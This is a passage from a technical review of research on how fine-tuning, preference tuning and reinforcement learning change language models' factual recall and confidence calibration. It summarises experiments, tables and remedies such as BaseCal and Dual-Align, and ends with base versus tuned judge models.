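Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes, when the model reproduced every training answer, they did a lot. The relationship was close to linear:

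accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If half the set is known and half unknown, learning only the known half gives an accuracy of 40.6%, and learning everything gives 36.4%.

Training on unknown facts made the model worse at recalling even facts it had known well. After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, it answered 55.8% of test questions about highly known facts correctly, compared with 98.4% after the same training on highly known facts.

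Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the effect in open models and followed it through training in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on held-out highly known facts. In the first one or two passes, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. That accuracy fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them.

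When Kaplan and colleagues left out the unknown facts, held-out accuracy stayed stable and ended at 95.8%, so the drop in accuracy came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself. They found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B.

### Why similar names interfere

Learning new facts might reduce a model's recall of old ones because its capacity is limited, or because SFT teaches it to answer whether or not it has the information. To test these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After training on a million new facts, accuracy on held-out facts had fallen by 39 points with the invented names and by no more than 4 with the identifiers. Under either explanation,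 the two sets should have caused similar damage, so neither fits well.

Similarity to real places fits the losses better. Kaplan and colleagues made two intermediate sets of names by replacing parts of the invented names with fragments of identifiers. They then measured how closely the base model's internal representation of each kind of name resembled those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. After training on 10,000 new facts, the loss was 2.1 points for identifiers (average similarity 0.45), 3.8 and 7.2 points for the mixtures (0.58 and 0.64), and 10.3 points for the invented names (0.71).

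Their explanation treats the model as a store of associations, in which each place has a vector k and each answer a vector u. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the score of any answer y for Milan by roughly

η × (u_y · (u_Greece − ū)) × (k_Bergadena · k_Milan),

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions, and the dot is a product that grows as two vectors align. Because Bergadena and Milan have similar vectors, the new fact also raises Greece's score for Milan. If Greece overtakes Italy, the model gives the wrong country. An identifier produces the same push, but its vector overlaps less with Milan's.

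The theory is less accurate about the effect of the number of facts. It predicts that the disturbance grows with the number of new facts times their average squared overlap. Given the similarities above, a million identifiers should do far more damage than 10,000 invented names, since 1,000,000 × 0.45² is about 40 times 10,000 × 0.71², but they did less. Kaplan and colleagues present the theory as qualitative, and it correctly predicts the order of the four sets when the number of facts is the same.

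They also concede that interference may damage the model's ability to retrieve a fact without erasing the fact. They measure the accuracy of answers, which would fall in either case.

### When a whole kind of fact is new

The distribution of unknown facts matters as well as their number. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject. They taught a model, usually Qwen2.5-1.5B, the biographies of 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of those 2,000, sometimes replacing those questions with ones about the 1,000 people it had never encountered, and tested it on the other half of the 2,000.

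When every training question about one attribute, such as a person's university, involved people unknown to the model, the model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half. Its accuracy on the other attributes and on real-world questions also fell, but by less.

When Dang and colleagues replaced only some of the questions about an attribute with questions about unknown people, accuracy fell little at first, then sharply once unknown people dominated. But after they also removed the remaining questions about known people, even a few unknown facts did severe damage. Removing questions also gave the model less practice with that attribute, which may explain part of the damage, but accuracy on real-world questions fell too. A developer who looks only at the overall share of unknown facts could therefore overlook a small batch of training data on an entirely unfamiliar subject.

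After learning unknown facts, the model also gave less weight to the person's name when answering. This weighting of earlier tokens is called attention, and penalizing changes to the attention layers' output reduced the damage. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, their model lost almost nothing, which seems to conflict with this result. But that model learned just 1% of the new facts, so it had little new knowledge to cause interference. Training the other layers can also shift attention, because those layers supply its inputs.

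### The amount and kind of tuning data

Fine-tuning on more data can lower a model's recall. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on questions about places. They sorted the training facts into five levels by how often the base model completed them correctly, and trained for one pass over the data.

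Researchers who fine-tuned models on different numbers of examples conclude that 240 work best whatever the kind of data, but their figures show that the effect of adding more depends heavily on how often the base model could already complete the training facts correctly. In the Llama-3-8B runs that they later analysed by parameter, going from 240 to 1,920 examples lowered accuracy from 55.33% to 44.96% when the base model had never completed the facts. Accuracy barely moved, from 59.32% to 58.80%, with facts the base model completed between a quarter and half of the time, and rose slightly with those it completed most reliably.

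Partly known facts made the best training data. Gekhman and colleagues' model also did better after training on "maybe known" facts than on "highly known" ones. Training on facts that the model retrieves unreliably may help it retrieve similar ones.

Ye and colleagues also compared the models' predictions for the first token of an answer. On facts that the base model had reliably completed, accuracy fell as the tuned model's predictions moved further from the base model's. To see which changes were responsible, they restored the most-changed parameters to their original values. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy after training on 1,920 examples, grouped by how often the base model had completed the training facts.

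| Parameters restored | Never completed | Over 25%, up to 50% of the time | Over 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.96 | 58.80 | 55.22 |
| 10% | 52.10 | 61.67 | 58.24 |
| 20% | 54.81 | 62.21 | 58.66 |
| 40% | 55.44 | 59.97 | 56.50 |
| 60% | 1.48 | 1.62 | 0.60 |

Restoring 20% of the parameters to their values before supervised fine-tuning (SFT) undid about 92% of the total change, yet accuracy rose in all three columns. Restoring 60% left the model unable to answer. Much of what SFT changed was unnecessary for the task and harmful to recall, but the model needed the rest to answer.

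This shows that a developer can recover a tuned model's factual recall without giving up everything it learned in tuning. The tuned model may not have still contained the missing facts, though, because the restored values come from the base model and could have reintroduced them.

### Whether tuning moves stored facts

Tuning doesn't appear to move facts to different parts of a model. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared released base, SFT and fully tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They asked each model to judge a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France". They then reran the false statement, replacing the hidden state at one layer and token with the corresponding state from the true statement. If the replacement pushed the answer from "false" towards "true", that position carried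 information about the fact.

Maps of these positions were almost identical before and after tuning, with correlations of about 0.98 or more in all seven Llama datasets. Du and colleagues set all values in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, which somewhat inflates the agreement.

In one experiment, hidden states from the base model nearly always worked when moved into the tuned model, but states from the tuned model often failed in the base model. This suggests that tuning adds new representations and keeps the old ones usable, rather than erasing them wholesale.

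However, judging whether "Paris is in France" is true is much easier than producing the area of Vygozero. A tuned model could store both facts in the same places as its base model and still have lost the precision needed to recall the area. Du and colleagues also didn't test Gemma 3, which had the largest recall gaps in Khalil and Mourad's study.

### What explains the gap in released chat models

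The scoring explanation accounts for part of the gap in tests on released base models and their tuned versions. The evidence that chat models store facts they don't produce also comes from released models, but Sok and colleagues had no base models for comparison, and Du and colleagues tested only true-or-false judgements. The evidence on new facts all comes from models that researchers fine-tuned themselves, mostly with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

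Kaplan and colleagues came closest to ordinary chat tuning when they trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below its peak, but only 2.6 points below its starting point. Interference of that size would explain little of a 30-point gap like Gemma 3's. Commercial developers may cause more interference by training on larger datasets. They also add preference tuning and reinforcement learning, which none of the interference experiments included.

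The evidence suggests that tuned models more likely fail to produce facts they still store than lose those facts, because several methods recover the answers without teaching the model anything new. It is still unclear which explanation applies to Gemma 3. Cueing both the base and tuned versions would help settle this, as would swapping hidden states between them on the area questions.

### Training remedies

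Developers can avoid much of the damage by leaving unfamiliar facts out of the tuning data. Gekhman and colleagues found that removing these facts made long training much safer without reducing accuracy. Stopping early also worked in their experiments, but it does not always prevent harm, since Ye and colleagues saw harm after a single pass through the data.

A developer who wants to add facts can penalise the model for drifting from its earlier predictions. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model for one pass on known facts, froze a copy, and then taught new facts to the original while keeping its token probabilities close to the copy's. With this penalty, accuracy on held-out facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Held-out accuracy was 91% with this method, compared with 78% to 84% for methods that restrained the weights instead of the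 predictions.

The method also worked on Alpaca. The model's score on held-out facts rose from 82.0% to 85.2%, and a judge preferred its replies slightly more often than those of the ordinarily tuned model. Training only the attention layers preserved facts even better, at 86.0%, but the judge preferred the resulting replies less often.

The remedy in *Knowing but Not Saying* applies the same principle to unrelated text. During medical training, the model also reads 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and a penalty keeps its predictions for them close to the original model's. This raised Llama's TriviaQA score from 43.95 to 51.62, about a third of the way back to its original 65.03. Qwen2.5-7B barely improved, going from 23.27 to 23.68 against an original 32.96. Ordinary next-token training on the same passages lowered Llama's score to 32.87. For the failures the researchers examined, the prompt with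 four examples was easier to apply and probably more effective.

The order of the data can help too. Dang and colleagues trained a model first on unknown facts and then on known ones, which made up 20% of the data. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and was consistently higher than when the same examples were shuffled together. Ending with known facts also helped with kinds of fact that those final examples didn't cover, so the model wasn't just relearning specific answers.

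Most of these remedies have to be built into training, so they can't help someone choosing among finished models. Restoring parameters is the exception, since it needs only the weights of a matched base and tuned model. Ye and colleagues tested it only on models they had fine-tuned themselves, though, and in a released chat model it might remove some of the ability to follow instructions along with the harmful changes.

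## How far each version's confidence can be trusted

A wrong answer does less damage when the model's confidence in it is low, because the user can check the answer or discard it. But confidence is a useful guide only if it matches accuracy. The match is usually closer in base models than in tuned ones, though the size of the difference depends on how researchers measure confidence.

### Measuring calibration

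Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, typically ten, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins that hold more answers:

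ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Suppose a model gives ten answers at 0.95 confidence and gets six right, then gives ten more at 0.55 and gets five right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.35 and 0.05. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 0.20.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. A model that is right 55% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.55 has an ECE of zero, but users can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one.

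### Three kinds of confidence

The easiest measure of confidence to obtain is token probability, the probability the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of one letter. For longer answers, researchers average over the tokens, which makes the result depend on length and wording. If a model gives the first token of a three-token name a probability of 0.86 and the other two almost 1, the geometric mean is 0.95, although the probability of the whole name is only about 0.86.

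Measuring confidence by agreement among samples avoids the problem that one answer can be worded in many ways. The researcher asks the same question many times and groups the answers by meaning. If 35 of 50 answers name Paris, the confidence in Paris is 0.70. A related measure, semantic entropy, is higher when the answers spread over more groups. Both measures require many calls to the model, and both can change when the question is rephrased. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) spread their samples over several paraphrases of each question instead of repeating one wording, and the resulting uncertainty scores separated right answers from wrong ones better.

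A researcher can also ask the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or as a phrase between "very low" and "very high". This works even when the model's token probabilities aren't available, but only if the model can follow the request. A method called P(True) combines stated confidence with token probability. The researcher asks the model whether an answer is correct and reads the probability of the token "true".

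### The early evidence

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that base models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, that larger models were better calibrated, and that RLHF often made calibration worse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also reported that GPT-4 was better calibrated before its later training than after.

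The answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single token, and pretraining directly trains token probabilities. It was less obvious that a base model's confidence would also be calibrated on open-ended questions, where it could phrase the same answer in many ways.

### Why predicting text can calibrate meanings

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, proposed an explanation. They group all the texts that a model could write in reply to a question by the answer they give, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together. If p(z | x) is the probability of text z in reply to question x, the probability of answer k is

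π(k | x) = the sum of p(z | x) over every text z that gives answer k.

The model's confidence is the probability of its likeliest answer, which researchers can estimate from agreement among samples.

The argument begins with a proof that a miscalibrated model could always lower its loss. For example, if a model is right only 60% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%, it could scale down the probabilities of all texts that give its most likely answer until they total 60%, and scale up the rest until they total 40%. The loss would rise by ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.154, on questions where the most likely answer is right, and fall by ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.288, where it is wrong. On average, it would fall by about 0.023 per question. So if no adjustment of this kind lowers the loss, the model is perfectly calibrated.

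Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that pretraining finds every such improvement that is easy to learn. They don't prove this, though they cite a theorem for a simpler case. The assumption is plausible because developers watch the loss on unseen text and stop training before it starts to rise.

How easily a model can learn the adjustment depends partly on whether it can predict its answer before writing it. A model writes one token at a time, so making "Paris" answers rarer means changing the probabilities of the first token. To do that, the model must already estimate how likely it is to answer Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the network has such estimates throughout the answer, a small addition to it can carry out the adjustment. This shows that a network could represent the adjustment, but not that training would produce it.

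According to this theory, a base model can be calibrated without knowing the right answer, as long as it can predict which answers it is likely to give. The questions must also resemble the pretraining text, so Nakkiran and colleagues expect the theory to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

### Why reinforcement learning and reasoning break the link

The theory relies on the pretraining loss, and reinforcement learning optimizes a different objective. Suppose for some kind of question the best answer is right 60% of the time and the only alternative is right the other 40%. If the model gives the best answer with probability q, the pretraining loss is lowest at q = 0.6. A reward of 1 for each right answer averages 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. Training for reward therefore pushes the model towards giving the same answer every time, although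 that answer is wrong 40% of the time.

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) makes this argument for the common forms of reinforcement learning and extends it to DPO. The DPO loss depends on how far training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, so it does not tie an answer's probability to how often that answer is right.

Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, also makes confidence a less reliable guide to accuracy. On a hard mathematics problem, a model usually can't predict its final answer before working through the steps, so even a base model lacks the early estimate it needs to adjust its confidence.

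Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They put five worked examples in every prompt and sampled 50 answers to each question.

Base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a full sentence, were nearly always well calibrated. Models with under a billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones. Many tuned models were miscalibrated, usually toward overconfidence.

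Base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on mathematics. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many samples gave a different one, which lowered the measured confidence. If 30 of 50 samples agree, for example, the confidence is only 0.6. Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on easier problems and overconfident on harder ones. Nakkiran and colleagues tested written reasoning only on mathematics, so their results don't show how it affects confidence in factual answers.

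The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism more directly by training small additions to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, which answers the original model would give. The models whose answers were easy to predict were also the best calibrated. This is a correlation across 15 combinations of model and answer style, but it supports the part of the theory with the weakest proof.

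Nakkiran and colleagues separated the effects of the training stages by comparing Mistral-7B with two models derived from it, one trained with SFT and the other with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO model was clearly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since SFT uses the same loss as pretraining. But the theory predicts good calibration only on questions like those in the training data, and SFT data may be quite different from trivia questions.

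### Confident errors in five matched pairs

High-confidence errors are the most harmful, because a rule that discards low-confidence answers lets them through. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted these errors in five matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. They asked each model 22,267 factual questions, 12,509 from PopQA and 9,758 from TriviaQA, and always took the most likely token. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities and counted an error as confident if that mean was at least 0.95.

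The table gives their counts and ECE. It also gives the share of all answers at 0.95 or above that were wrong, calculated from the same counts.

| Pair | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Increase | Share of confident answers wrong, base to tuned | ECE, base to tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1× | 3.9% to 24.8% | 0.097 to 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4× | 2.6% to 25.6% | 0.042 to 0.400 |
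| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7× | 2.6% to 10.7% | 0.018 to 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0× | 3.2% to 10.5% | 0.017 to 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8× | 3.7% to 23.5% | 0.066 to 0.371 |

The increases of 10 to 35 times overstate how much less trustworthy a confident answer becomes, because tuned models give high confidence far more often, to right answers as well as wrong ones. Tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave 5,592 confident answers, while its base version gave 1,444. The share of confident answers that are wrong accounts for this difference, and it rises three- to tenfold. Among answers with a confidence of 0.95 or above, about one in 30 is wrong for these base models, compared with between one in ten and one in four for the tuned ones.

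Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors without knowing which model had produced them and confirmed 493 as false, so faulty marking doesn't explain the errors.

Asking again doesn't expose most of these errors either. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers at a moderate temperature, the tuned models repeated the same wrong answer for 68.4% of the confident errors. Agreement among samples separated 500 confident errors from 500 confident right answers barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.535 for tuned Mistral-7B and 0.516 for tuned Qwen3-8B. The spread of the final token probabilities worked somewhat better, at 0.686 and 0.732.

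### How much comes from the chat format

Huang and colleagues also counted confident errors under three prompt conditions. The base model received an instruction, two worked examples and the question. The tuned model received the question once in its chat format and once as text without chat markers.

| Pair | Base, with examples | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, bare text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
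| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Even with bare text instead of the chat format, the tuned models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions. Removing the chat format eliminated 47% of the tuned model's confident errors for Mistral, 59% for Qwen3 and 83% for Llama. Huang and colleagues conclude that the weights account for most of the overconfidence and the chat format for a smaller part, but these counts don't support that for every model. The comparison also doesn't isolate the weights, because the bare prompt lacked the instruction and examples that the base model received, at least in the version printed in the paper's appendix.

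On multiple-choice questions, the changes that tuning makes to the weights harm calibration much more than the chat format does. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, measuring confidence from the probabilities of the four answer letters. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the tuned models without the chat format, and 0.220 with it. The tuned models were more accurate but worse calibrated. The chat format may matter less here because the answer is one letter, which leaves little room for differences in phrasing.

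### Conflicting counts

The exact figures in *The Alignment Paradox* are unreliable, because its tables give different counts of confident errors for the same models. In the main comparison, tuned Qwen3-8B makes 1,768 confident errors and its base version makes 50, so the tuned model makes about 35 times as many. In the prompt comparison, the counts are 924 and 92, or about 10 times as many. Base Llama-3.1-8B makes 38, 63 or 23 confident errors, depending on the table.

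The accuracy figures conflict too. In the main comparison, base Mistral-7B answers 52.3% of the questions correctly and its tuned version 41.6%. But in a breakdown by question set, the tuned model is ahead on both PopQA and TriviaQA. The paper therefore doesn't help settle whether tuning reduces a model's recall.

Huang and colleagues don't explain these differences. Still, confident errors increase greatly after tuning in all of these tables, which agrees with what Nakkiran and colleagues and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found using other measures of confidence. The increase is well supported, but the figure of 10 to 35 times is best treated as a rough estimate.

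### What each training stage adds

Huang and colleagues followed the Tülu 3 version of Llama-3.1-8B through its training to find when the confident errors arise. The answers stayed about three tokens long throughout, so length can't explain the trend. First-token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible first tokens.

| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers wrong | First-token entropy |
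|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4.1% | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 258 | 8.1% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 621 | 11.6% | 2.15 |
| After reinforcement learning | 852 | 13.5% | 1.94 |

Every stage made the model more confident and its confident answers less reliable. SFT alone doubled the share of confident answers that were wrong.

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found that SFT harms calibration. It measured confidence as the average probability of an answer's tokens. On TriviaQA, the ECE of Olmo 2 7B was 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after reinforcement learning, and the base model was better calibrated than all three. By this measure, most of the final model's error was already present after SFT.

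These results seem to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding of a well-calibrated SFT model. The conflict may come partly from how confidence was measured. SFT teaches a model a regular style, which makes its words more predictable and raises their average probability, even if the model is as unsure as before whether to answer Paris or Rome. Such changes in style don't affect agreement among samples. The training data also differed, and whether SFT preserves or damages calibration may depend on the data.

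A second series of models shows how strongly an answer's style can affect token probability. In the series from Mistral to the chat model Zephyr, confident errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The SFT model wrote whole sentences of about 11 tokens, and ordinary words such as "the" and "official" pulled the average token probability below the 0.95 threshold. With the threshold lowered to 0.80, the SFT model made 1,473 confident errors and the base model 1,341.

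### Whether the DPO theorem explains these errors

Huang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why DPO makes models overconfident. Let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, minus the same amount for the rejected answer. The DPO loss for the pair is −ln σ(βΔ), where β is a constant and σ is the logistic function. Its slope with respect to Δ is

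−β × σ(−βΔ),

which is negative for every finite Δ. Training can therefore always lower the loss by widening the gap. If the model has no knowledge that favours either answer, they argue, it widens the gap by inflating its confidence.

The slope is never zero, but it soon becomes small. When βΔ reaches 4, the slope is less than 4% of its starting value, so an ordinary training run ends with a modest gap.

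The theorem also covers only the pairs in the training data, whereas the errors occur on other questions. Huang and colleagues checked that their test questions had almost no overlap with the 3,000 pairs used in their DPO runs. The theorem can therefore explain the errors only if widening the gap on training pairs makes the model more confident about everything. This may well happen, since the model uses the same weights for all questions, and the steady fall in first-token entropy is consistent with it, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The theorem also doesn't apply to SFT, which increased confident errors too.

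Their own training runs suggest that a short period of DPO adds few confident errors. They started from a tuned Mistral-7B that made 1,615 such errors. One pass through the 3,000 pairs raised this only to 1,630. Eight passes raised it to 2,409, but after ten it had fallen to 2,137, even though the gap between the model's top token and the runner-up was still growing.

Huang and colleagues also tried a version of DPO that stops rewarding a wider gap beyond a limit, which is lower when the starting model is less certain. After eight passes, this model made 1,559 confident errors, 35% fewer than with ordinary DPO but only about 3% fewer than the starting model. Its accuracy was 47.6%, compared with 43.8% for ordinary DPO. The limit prevented most of the harm from prolonged training but left almost all of the existing overconfidence.

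### Higher confidence in a model's own answers

Asking a tuned model to state its confidence doesn't remove the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked their six pairs of models how likely each of the four options in an MMLU question was to be correct. The tuned models were generally worse calibrated than the base models, however they were asked.

Stated confidence was poorly calibrated even in base models. With P(True), base Gemma 3 27B had an ECE of 0.043 and the tuned version in chat had 0.318. When the models were asked for a percentage, their ECEs were 0.521 and 0.677. This test is demanding because three of every four options are wrong, so a model that always answered "80%" would have an ECE of 0.55.

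Stated confidence can still be a better guide to correctness than token probability in some tuned models. For tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, Tan and colleagues found an expected calibration error of 0.269 for stated confidence and 0.453 for average token probability. On TriviaQA the two were almost equal.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that tuned models report more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own reply. To test this, they put the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's message, then asked for the model's confidence. On MMLU, average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by 16 percentage points using P(True), 18 points using a stated percentage and 27 points using the verbal scale. For GPT-5.2, a commercial model, the increases were 8, 11 and 22 points.

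The models hadn't chosen most of these answers, because the researchers inserted all four options in turn. The higher confidence therefore came from where the answer appeared in the conversation, and it applied to wrong answers as well as right ones. Only one of the four options can be correct, but average confidence across them added up to between 198% and 315% when they appeared in the assistant's turn, depending on the method, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared in the user's message.

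Some of the difference may come from the wording, because the request for a percentage mentioned "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other. The effect also varied between models. The stated percentage rose by 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and by 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

This finding suggests an easy fix: copying the model's answer into a new user message before asking how likely it is to be right. Calibration improved in nearly every test, including on math problems and open questions. But any change that lowers confidence tends to improve the calibration of an overconfident model, so the improvement doesn't show that the model judges answers more accurately. For Qwen3 4B, moving the answer to the user's message lowered P(True) by 16 points, yet the ECE improved by only 0.002.

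### Repairs that use prompts or thresholds

Other methods applied while a model is answering have achieved little. Huang and colleagues tested several on sets that were half confident errors and half confident right answers. Telling the tuned Qwen3-8B to admit uncertainty made it withdraw or correct 75% of its confident errors, but also lose 35% of its right answers. When methods had to keep at least 97% of the right answers, none removed more than about 8% of the errors.

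A stricter threshold helped slightly more. Among all answers with at least 0.95 confidence, 74.6% were right for tuned Mistral-7B and 73.8% for tuned Qwen3-8B. Discarding the least confident fifth of these answers raised accuracy to 77.7% and 79.3%, respectively.

### Further fine-tuning

If reinforcement learning damages calibration because of its objective, training the model with the pretraining loss again might restore calibration. Xie and colleagues did this by applying supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to Qwen3-4B, whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning. Their seven tasks included classification, mathematics and trivia. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen label. For open answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes".

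Supervised fine-tuning cut the average expected calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034. It also raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, which means confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. Further reinforcement learning or direct preference optimization on the same data made confidence less reliable.

For the open tasks, Xie and colleagues trained the model on its own correct answers instead of those supplied with the data. On a set of mathematics problems, training on the supplied solutions lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on its own solutions raised it to 94.6%.

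These results confirm that later training can repair the damage. But the training data covered all seven test tasks and included the same "Is this answer correct?" questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the repair would carry over to unfamiliar kinds of question.

### Using the base model to correct the tuned one

When a tuned model's base model is also available, it can be used to correct the tuned model's confidence without labelled answers. In the simpler version of BaseCal, the tuned model still writes the answer that the user sees, but the confidence is the average probability that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens, given the question.

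Tan and colleagues tested this on three tuned models. The table shows ECE computed from the tuned model's own token probabilities and from the base model's.

| Tuned model | TriviaQA, own | TriviaQA, base | Natural Questions, own | Natural Questions, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.453 | 0.246 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.556 | 0.316 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.212 | 0.027 | 0.440 | 0.230 |

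For two models, the method nearly eliminated calibration error on TriviaQA and roughly halved it on Natural Questions, where it remained considerable. It also worked for larger models, reducing the expected calibration error of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA from 0.209 to 0.044.

The theory of semantic calibration doesn't fully explain this success. The theory concerns a base model's confidence in its own answers, grouped by meaning, whereas BaseCal scores a single text that another model wrote, so unusual phrasing could lower a correct answer's score. This matters less for short factual answers than it would for essays, which Tan and colleagues didn't test.

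Running a second model takes more compute, so they also developed a version that needs less. They trained a single linear layer to convert the tuned model's final hidden states into those of the base model, then passed the result through the base model's output layer. The average ECE over five question sets was 0.186, compared with 0.164 for the full method. Such a simple conversion would not work so well if tuning had destroyed the information behind the base model's confidence.

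A developer who has labelled answers can instead use temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Temperature scaling often gave a lower ECE than BaseCal on the question set used to choose the constant. On other question sets its ECE was worse by 0.089 on average, while the linear layer did equally well on familiar and unfamiliar sets.

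The base model can also help choose the temperature. An earlier method, DACA, sets the temperature so that the tuned model's confidence matches the base model's on unlabelled multiple-choice questions. DACA uses only questions on which the two models agree. When they disagree, the tuned model may be right because of something it learned in tuning, and matching the base model's low confidence in that answer would make the tuned model underconfident.

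Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, also used the questions on which the two versions disagree. They compared the versions' predictions layer by layer. When the versions agreed on the answer, their predictions stayed similar until the end, where the tuned version became more confident. When they disagreed, their predictions diverged sharply at one of the middle layers. For those questions, the paper's method, Dual-Align, compares how steadily each version's support for its answer develops after that layer, and gives less weight to matching the final confidence.

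Dual-Align reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama-3.1-8B from 10.8% to 2.9%, while DACA reduced it to 7.8%. For Gemma 3 27B, Dual-Align reduced ECE from 23.8% to 5.2%, and DACA reduced it to 16.8%. Dual-Align adjusts the temperature, which never affects which option the model ranks first, so the tuned model keeps its accuracy. Dual-Align needs the base model only while choosing the temperature, whereas BaseCal needs at least the base model's output layer for every answer.

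## Scores given by base and by tuned judges

A judge model scores a text by predicting the next token, and the score is the number it predicts. In tests of matched pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned judges' scores often bunch together, as one might expect from models that put more of their probability on a few answers. In most cases, the tuned judges still agree with people more closely than the base judges do.

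### Getting a score from each version

To score translations, a base model needs a pattern to continue. An evaluator can supply one by writing out several sentences with their translations, each followed by "Score:" and the number a person gave it. The prompt ends with a new sentence, its translation and "Score:", and the model's next token is the score. The examples show the format and the scale's range and direction, so they should include poor, middling and good translations.

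A tuned model can work from a rubric, a written description of what the scores mean. For example, 0 might mean that the translation has lost the meaning, 5 that it keeps the meaning but reads awkwardly, and 9 that it is accurate and fluent. The prompt then asks for only the score. Writing a rubric requires no human ratings, unlike prompting with examples, which requires a few. As with factual questions, a fair comparison gives the base and tuned versions the same examples and tests the rubric separately.

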